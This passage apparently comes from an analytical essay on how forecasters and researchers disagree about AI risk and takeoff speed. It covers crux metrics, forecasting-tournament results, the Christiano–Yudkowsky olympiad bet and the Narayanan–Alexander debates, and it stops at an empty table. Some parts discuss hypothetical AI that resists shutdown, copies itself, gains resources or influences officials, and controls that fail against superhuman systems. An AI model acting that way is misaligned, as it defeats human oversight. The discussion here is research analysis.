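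disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The odds for a probability a are a/(1 − a). The value of discrimination is the forecasters' current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer to C.

In the report's example, Alice thinks AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster and Bob thinks it has a 1% chance. Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming, and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Both think disaster would be 60% likely if AGI arrived. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would fall to 0.4%. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It will fall to zero if AGI arrives and rise to about 1.53 if it doesn't.

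To average these outcomes, the researchers need a single probability for AGI. They multiply Alice's odds of 99 to 1 by Bob's odds of 1 to 99 and take the square root, which gives even odds, or 50%. The expected disagreement is then about 0.77, so the value of discrimination is about 0.52. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux, which should reduce disagreement, while one with a negative value is a divergent crux.

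The same arithmetic works for takeoff. Suppose U is "by 2040, AI does most of the work that people were paid for in 2025", and C is "by 2030, a leading AI company hands all its research over to AI". A hypothetical forecaster who expects a fast takeoff thinks C is 60% likely, and one who expects gradual diffusion thinks it is 20% likely.

| | Fast forecaster's P(U) | Slow forecaster's P(U) | Simple gap | Logarithmic disagreement |
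|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 4% | 46 points | 0.63 |
| If C happens | 70% | 12% | 58 points | 0.72 |
| If C does not happen | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 0.20 |

If C happens, both forecasters raise their estimates, and the slow one's triples, yet the simple gap between them grows by 12 points. Both have done exactly what they said they would, but an onlooker might conclude from the wider gap that the slow forecaster had ignored the evidence. In relative terms they have moved closer together, because the fast forecaster's estimate has gone from 12.5 times the slow one's to about six times. The simple gap is easy to understand, while the logarithmic gap gives more weight to small probabilities, so it helps to know which one someone is using.

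C is still a convergent crux. The combined probability that it happens is about 38%, which gives an expected logarithmic disagreement of 0.39 and a value of discrimination of 0.24. The expected simple gap also shrinks, from 46 points to about 33. All the narrowing comes from the case where C doesn't happen, because the fast forecaster would then lower their probability a lot.

Nobody can consistently expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so each forecaster expects the gap to narrow because the other's forecast moves. The fast forecaster expects the slow one's forecast to rise to an average of 8%, while the slow forecaster expects the fast one's to fall to an average of 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such differences are an opportunity for a bet, since each person thinks the other will be surprised.

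Resolving a divergent crux can widen a disagreement, which may seem paradoxical because learning the truth should not drive people apart. In the 2023 project, the clearest example was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. One worried participant would lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers did, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic, whose estimate was almost zero, would not change it either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so the gap between the two was more likely to widen slightly.

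However, part of this effect comes from how the measure combines probabilities. The worried participant thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds, and would have expected the simple gap to stay at about 30 points. The gap widens, on average, only because the measure also uses the sceptic's estimate of 1%. A small negative value is therefore weak evidence that a question will increase disagreement.

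### Why promising cruxes fail

Vague wording can ruin a question about something that matters to both sides. Many people who worry about AI expect capable systems to seek resources and resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The 2023 project asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models "independently demonstrating" such behaviour by 2030. One participant objected that his answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was essentially meaningless. The median person on each side would have learned nothing from the answer. But a related question was one of the project's best. It asked whether a specialist testing organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down.

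Two people may imagine different events even when a question is worded precisely. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a program that meets the criteria in a harmless, technical way. They then report how they would react to different events, and the answer may disappoint both of them when it comes. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this suggestion to Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report.

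It can also be unclear what a forecaster should hold constant. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the risk from AI if America passes strict safety laws. The laws might reduce the risk, but Congress might have passed them only because something alarming had happened, in which case their passage is a sign of higher risk. Most participants seem to have taken such clues into account. Readers therefore cannot tell from their answers whether they thought a policy would help, and it would be a mistake to treat a list of cruxes as policy recommendations.

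Other cruxes matter to only one side. The worried group's forecasts depended heavily on what safety researchers would come to think, while most sceptics would not have changed theirs at all. Investigating such a question can help the person who cares about it, but it won't persuade the other. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing the other person's way of breaking up the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. A sceptic who tried this might find a step they had never thought worth considering. Or the two might find that they agree about each step but differ in how much they distrust long chains of steps, a disagreement that no single event will settle.

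Forecasters also cannot add up the effects of several weak cruxes. If each of ten questions would close 5% of a gap, the ten together might close much less than half of it, because the answers are related. For example, if AI can run a research project alone, it can probably also write most of the code. Several surprises at once might also move people more than the separate figures suggest, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants about combinations.

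All these measures depend on people's predictions about their own future opinions. Kahneman's protocol requires scientists to write these predictions down because scientists are good at explaining away results they dislike, and forecasters may be just as prone to this. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters when questions begin to resolve in 2030, to check whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

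## Two experiments in which forecasters argued over AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about AI to argue at length. In both studies, they forecast whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not how quickly it would change the economy. These questions are separate, since someone could expect a fast takeoff that goes well or a gradual diffusion that ends badly. But the sceptics of AI risk tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and the case for gradual diffusion also rests on that assumption. Their response to weeks of contrary argument is therefore useful evidence about how the takeoff dispute might go.

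### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate and long-run risk in general. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores over the next two years to human extinction by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* described the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that together they should converge on good forecasts.

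The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and correctly guessed what other participants would forecast. They wanted to find out whether these skills indicate reliable long-range judgement.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the median forecasts. The experts in its top two rows are AI specialists.

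| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for disease and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is and not about AI in particular.

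According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format in comments under the announcement. One doubted they had ever had a productive disagreement in a thread where people reply at different times, and had wanted to set up calls. Another said most replies took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the subject. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

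Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. Perfect reasoners would have learned from one another. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

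The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An unbiased forecaster who expects a fast takeoff would produce the same pattern, because they expect a few fairly ordinary years followed by extraordinary ones. The mistake about other people's opinions is harder to explain without bias, though it may only mean that worried people mostly talk to each other.

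The tournament's forecasts may also depend on how people were asked to answer. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's employees thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it on them.

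### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

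| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
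| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, and both dates were too late. But the four results are related, because most of them can be explained by a single surprise, how quickly language models improved, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

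In all these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI tests and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. A plausible reason is that companies can improve software without much new construction, whereas hydrogen plants need sites, equipment and buyers. If so, the results fit the view, shared by both camps in the takeoff dispute, that progress is currently quick in the laboratory and slow outside it. They don't show whether much better AI would help companies build hydrogen plants faster.

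Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The success of the no-change rule is weak evidence for the sceptics' assumption about the world, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, the same rule would have done very badly.

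The Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was correlated with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that better forecasters agree with them. This is a fairly weak test, because someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI in 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

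### The collaboration of 2023

Critics attributed the failure to converge to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. Scott Alexander suggested that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing these alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. One participant complained that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

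The Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one subject. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 members of the worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended or approved them.

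Before the discussions, the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The organisers moderated about 35 one-hour calls between opponents, who helped come up with the roughly 250 possible cruxes.

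The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
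| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group. The gap between the medians had shrunk by a fifth, but little of that can be attributed to their arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the response of governments and the public. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without arguing, so nobody can tell how much the estimates would have fallen anyway.

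The sceptics did not clearly move towards the others. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typing error. The group's mean forecast fell, while its median rose.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the research in the peer-reviewed journal Risk Analysis. Such firm results are not unusual for adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated.

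### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two groups misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, everyone was asked for the best three arguments on each side. The worried participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out and that killing everyone is very hard. The sceptics could explain the opposing arguments that AI was improving quickly and that nobody knew how to make it share human goals. Each group's account of the other side's arguments was close to what the other side wrote.

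However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list left out its first claim, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This matters because each side thought the other's outcome required an unlikely series of events. People who disagree about which outcome is the default can understand each other's remaining arguments and still find them irrelevant.

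Rosenberg and colleagues accept that some deeper misunderstanding may have remained. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three of the 11 worried participants and one sceptic were not. Misunderstanding probably explains a little of the gap, but 80 hours of work should have cleared up most simple misunderstandings.

### Did they expect different things by 2030?

The groups may also have disagreed about the next few years but would agree about the risk once those years had passed. To test this, participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened, for every possible crux that the organisers turned into a question. The table gives the medians for five of the events.

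| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Worried group: chance | Sceptics: chance | Worried group: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI writes and deploys AI independently | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Government requires tests of AI models before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
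| American economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| World output grows by 15% in a year, before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |

The question about testers was the best convergent crux. Rosenberg and colleagues paired sceptics with worried participants and ranked the pairs by how much the answer should narrow their disagreement. For the middle pair, it would cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. Their median estimate would rise tenfold if they saw this one, though they didn't expect to. If 2030 came without such a finding, the worried group would become slightly less worried, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

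The groups often disagreed widely about near-term questions that had no bearing on their forecasts of the risk. They were 70 percentage points apart on whether the government would require testing, yet the median member of each group did not expect the answer to change their risk forecast. The same was true of economic growth above 4%. Rosenberg and colleagues had expected growth to matter more, since people often discuss it as a sign of transformative AI.

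This result does not apply to the takeoff dispute, which is about the speed of economic change itself. Seven years of American growth at over 4% would be strong evidence against very gradual diffusion, even if it did not change anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

The question about 15% growth comes closer to that dispute. For the median worried participant, the answer was worth about 9% of the most they could possibly learn, more than for any other question, while for the median sceptic it was worth almost nothing. The worried group's median estimate of the risk would be 26% if the growth happened and about 20% if it didn't. A difference that small would make the answer worth only about half a percent of the maximum, so individual members must have expected their estimates to move much further than the medians suggest. One wrote that such growth would instead lower their estimate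 to perhaps 25%, because it would mean that humanity had lived through at least a year of extremely capable AI.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because participants only said what they would think if each event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what participants would think if it didn't happen, using the rule that a forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible future values. When an event is likely, a small change in the stated answer causes a large change in the calculated one. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks a testing law is 80% likely. If she says the law would lower the risk to 23%, her calculated estimate without the law is 33%. If she says 21%, it is 41%. Many participants answered after about ten minutes' thought, so errors of two points must have been common.

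Answering the best single question would close only about 5% of the gap. Nobody asked the participants about combinations of questions, so the study can't show how much of the gap several answers combined would close.

The Institute suggests that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. That is true of many disputes, but a large gap can depend on one event if each side is confident of the opposite answer. The takeoff dispute may be more like this, since the two camps expect different things from automated AI research.

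Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk, and for the median worried participant, whether AI safety researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take it as a sign of important new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. Relying on this sign is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for everyone else, the group may take a long time to react to evidence that all its members have seen.

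### A disagreement about when

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

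So the sceptics expected AI to keep advancing, but they thought at least about 350 years would pass between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that is in charge. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. The long delay the sceptics expected is the clearest sign in either study that people can agree about AI's capability and still disagree enormously about its effects.

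The year 2450 is a forecast of when AI will have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, not of when it will transform the economy. AI could take over most paid work, and change society beyond recognition, long before it had that much power. The Institute lists the sceptics' long delay among the results it cannot yet explain.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, much closer than their forecasts for this century, which differed more than a hundredfold. However, this question covered both a longer period and a broader list of disasters. A separate question suggests that the longer period mattered a good deal, because the groups still disagreed widely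 about a less extreme outcome than existential catastrophe when the deadline was 2100. The worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then, and the sceptics gave 1%.

### How far to trust a long argument

The last explanation was that the groups differed in their general outlook. Besides having different starting points, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this difference may not be general. The Institute would need to know whether the worried group also trusts long arguments about other subjects before calling it that.

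Another reader thought the difference came from the positions the two sides were defending. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come, usually in several steps. Proponents of a fast takeoff have to do this when they explain how automated research could speed up its own progress.

The first reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He thought that an argument that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception.

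This reply would be strong if superforecasters' track records carried over to AI. The later scoring of the tournament gives some reason to doubt this, because the superforecasters gave the actual AI results less than half the probability that the experts did. But the experts' better forecasts of test scores don't show that the long argument is right, because mathematics scores aren't evidence about its most disputed steps, which concern what goals AI would develop and whether it could kill everyone.

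## Direct debates between the two camps, from early bets to a joint statement

For many years before *AI 2027* appeared, people had argued about how suddenly AI would change the world. They wrote a great deal but made very few bets that anyone could settle.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, perhaps inside a single project. Hanson expected many organisations to improve AI piece by piece, so that none got far ahead. They never agreed on an event that would show which of them was right, so Yudkowsky's later claim that events had fit his view better than Hanson's was only his opinion.

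Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among its followers to that of the Scopes Trial. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, and his position became less relevant as machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. In Alexander's account, Paul Christiano then took up the case for gradual change.

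Christiano and Yudkowsky tried harder to find a test when they argued in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually on measurable things, including how well it makes further AI progress without human help. Yudkowsky thought progress would leap once AI passed some level of ability, as it had when humans emerged from earlier hominids. But they struggled to turn this into a bet. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano offered odds on a similar event, four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use.

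Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits. The public challenge that inspired the bet also required the AI to be open-source, but Yudkowsky dropped that condition and bet that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule that would usually pick the sixth.

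He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard", or very sudden, takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If he was consistent, not seeing one would lower the first figure only to about 28%, because he already expected that outcome.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company's model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the bet would be conceded if there was a credible public announcement about an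 AI built before 15 July. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market paid out to those who had bet on a gold medal.

Yudkowsky had won, but by very little. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by two to one, because he had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had. Without a gold medal, the onlooker would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Taking both possibilities together, an onlooker in 2022 could expect the result to remove only about 1% of their uncertainty about which man to trust. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

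The contest also happened to be a poor test of AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which Chen rated among the three hardest since 2000. The five problems that the models solved were all rated 25 or below, and in May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30. No AI found the right answer to the sixth problem, so Christiano's more confident prediction held even though he lost the bet. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, because each model submitted a single attempt and made no logical errors in five proofs.

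Christiano had warned that luck would matter a lot, because with four contests to choose from, one of them would probably suit machines. He had also noted that few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, so a surprise there would be little evidence about his central claim that progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. When the result came in, one commenter admitted losing track of what the two men had disagreed about.

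### What would change Narayanan's mind

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan looked for a better test in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). They concentrated on whether AI would have to learn each job by doing it inside real organisations. Narayanan thought it usually would, and that this would slow progress. Cotra thought training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. She imagined that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real examples an AI needed to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand.

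Besides the working personal assistant mentioned earlier, Narayanan named several results that would count against him:

- A company develops a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, planning weddings or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He thought the cost would soon fall.
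- Records from inside AI companies show staff deferring to AI across many kinds of work, with AI acting at the level of a team leader and moving significant sums of money.

He called the last of these "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Cotra was less specific about what would reassure her, but said she hoped AI would need huge amounts of data for each job, because its dangers would then show up first in smaller forms. If companies kept having to collect data job by job, her main worry ought to fade.

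She worried that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, without perfecting products along the way. The public would then have little warning. She thought Narayanan was asking when AI would reach its most cautious users, in medicine or law, while she was asking where the first explosive effects would appear. Harmful uses might come early because regulation and customers' preferences don't hold them back.

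They made some progress on smaller points. Narayanan attributed the shortage of useful agents to a gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably. Cotra replied that AI might lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes, and that reliability could improve quickly once it had them. He accepted that the gap could close quickly, though he expected it to take a long time. She also asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather restrict the materials, but could accept some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and no comparable model was freely available.

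Both wanted AI companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic came closer to showing this than anything before it. However, it only partly meets Narayanan's condition, because its main estimates were of how fast research was going, while his test was how far people had handed over decisions.

### Debates with Kokotajlo, and Alexander's reply

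In June 2025, Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). The hosts presented them as opposites, but they quickly found that both expected the economy of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. Kokotajlo said AI was spreading slowly, at about the speed he had predicted. In his scenario, the changes of 2027 happen inside AI companies, and new factories start going up in 2028.

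They disagreed about what happens after that. Kokotajlo thought an army of superintelligences could fully automate the economy in about a year, not twenty. His model was the Second World War, when America converted car factories to make planes. He guessed that AI better than the best human managers could do something similar in a third or a fifth of the time, if fear of China persuaded the government to cut regulations. Narayanan asked why AI only slightly better than the best humans would transform growth at all. Kokotajlo answered that such AIs would also work many times faster than people. He added that in many fields the best people already finish a job in perhaps a quarter of the usual time, which suggests to him that the limit is some way beyond them. This is a reasonable argument about skill, but a factory also needs machines and materials, and for those he has to rely mostly on the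 wartime comparison.

Kokotajlo also asked Narayanan for a scenario of his own. Narayanan would not choose one future for the whole world, but he described one for software. Over a couple of decades, firms might stop selling the same program to hundreds of customers and have AI write a new one for each. Engineers would then mainly talk to customers and work out what they needed.

Other members of the two groups, including Eli Lifland and Sayash Kapoor, also debated. Scott Alexander then wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. It disputes six claims, though self-improvement remains his central crux. On adoption, he argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that only three groups of them matter much to the scenario: AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.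 Once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

This clarification was important because a hospital that takes twenty years to trust AI would do little to slow a takeoff that began in a data centre. It also exposed a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which explicitly leaves out military AI. But Alexander's three groups can't transform an economy alone. To extend his argument to ordinary hospitals and factories, he must also claim that superintelligence could overcome political and physical obstacles, which is the claim Narayanan and Kapoor most firmly reject.

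Alexander also objected to their calling catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero. He compared this to early 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a good argument against ignoring uncertain dangers, but it is weaker evidence of how likely this one is, because people in 2020 knew of many earlier pandemics.

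In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. One of their examples was the claim that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting. Alexander had answered that there was no reason for evolution to have brought humans to the highest possible forecasting skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor counted people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so in their view an argument about biology did not address the claim.

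Narayanan and Kapoor did not set out their own cruxes as a list, so the table draws on both sides' essays and conversations.

| Question | Who relies on it | The other side's view |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve itself until it is far more capable than people? | Alexander and his colleagues | Not soon, and it would still face obstacles outside the AI |
| Can better design overcome the obstacles outside an AI system? | Narayanan and Kapoor, who say no | Superintelligence could work through them much faster than people do |
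| Can AI learn a job without long practice in the real world? | Narayanan and Cotra | Narayanan doubts it, while Cotra thinks it plausible |
| Do the boldest or the most cautious users set the pace? | Alexander, who says the boldest | What matters is how many people use AI, how much and for what |
| Can people control powerful AI that does not share their goals? | Both sides | Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't even particularly hard, while Alexander expects control to work only at first |

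Self-improvement is a poor shared crux. Alexander would lose most of his case if it didn't happen, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to the second row if it did. The third row is a more promising crux. An AI that mastered a real job with little real-world practice would directly weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and repeated failures to build one would weaken Kokotajlo's.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought live, moderated conversations worked better than written replies, and said they had taken part in eight to ten over the past year. People can ask basic questions more freely when they know the recording will be edited before release. Alexander was friendly as well as critical in his reply, calling the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

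### The joint statement of November 2025

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for his work on the security of AI systems, got the two groups to write together. In July 2025 he, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen attended a workshop at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini drafted a statement based on this and other conversations, and the others rewrote it several times until it represented their views. Asterisk published it on 12 November.

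The statement makes eleven points, of which the first five are mostly forecasts. Before strong AGI, AI would be a normal technology. Automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up, but not dramatically. AI would be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and workers could usually switch to other tasks. Strong AGI, if developed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but still fail unpredictably at tasks such as booking a flight in 2029. Strong AGI probably would not arrive before 2029, when the world would look basically as it did in 2025. AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

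Large disagreements remained within several of these points. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* writers expected developers to fix the unreliability that makes AI bad at chores, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Everyone agreed that high test scores overstate how useful AI is, but they disagreed about how much.

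The six points on safety and policy are firmer. The group agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, and that tests would keep missing some failures. It therefore said that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions. It also agreed that outside auditors should examine powerful models during and at the end of training, that independent researchers should have legal protection, and that governments need their own technical experts. The group considered the spread of AI through the economy generally good, but did not want to push AI into everything as fast as possible. It agreed that rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous, so information about capabilities, safety methods and accidents should reach the public quickly.

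Even here the two groups had different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor value alignment but rely more on other ways of controlling AI. The *AI 2027* writers agree about weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential for strong AGI. They also think people might one day hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe.

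### How much had they really moved?

Most of this agreement predated the joint statement. Kokotajlo's scenario already showed a fairly ordinary economy in 2027, as he and Narayanan had found on the podcast five months earlier. Alexander's reply had also listed transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as shared aims. The titles "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" had led the public to assume that the two camps disagreed about the next few years.

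The wording also made it easier for both camps to sign. The statement says it is "possible" that AI will do extremely well on tests by 2027 or 2028, and that nobody would be "that surprised" if AI still bungled flight bookings in 2029. Someone could sign whether they thought either outcome was 30% or 80% likely. These sentences rule out some caricatures of each side, but they can hide large disagreements about probability.

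The clearest shift was in the expected date of strong AGI. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he could not consistently have agreed with the joint statement's claim that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November he and Lifland had moved their medians later, and Larsen had moved his from 2031 to 2033. They agreed with the claim, though "only barely", according to the statement. But they did not attribute the change to anything Narayanan or Kapoor had said. Narayanan and Kapoor had given no date, so they did not have to change their position.

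### The forecasts a year later

By the end of 2026, several of the shared forecasts were in trouble:

| What the group expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
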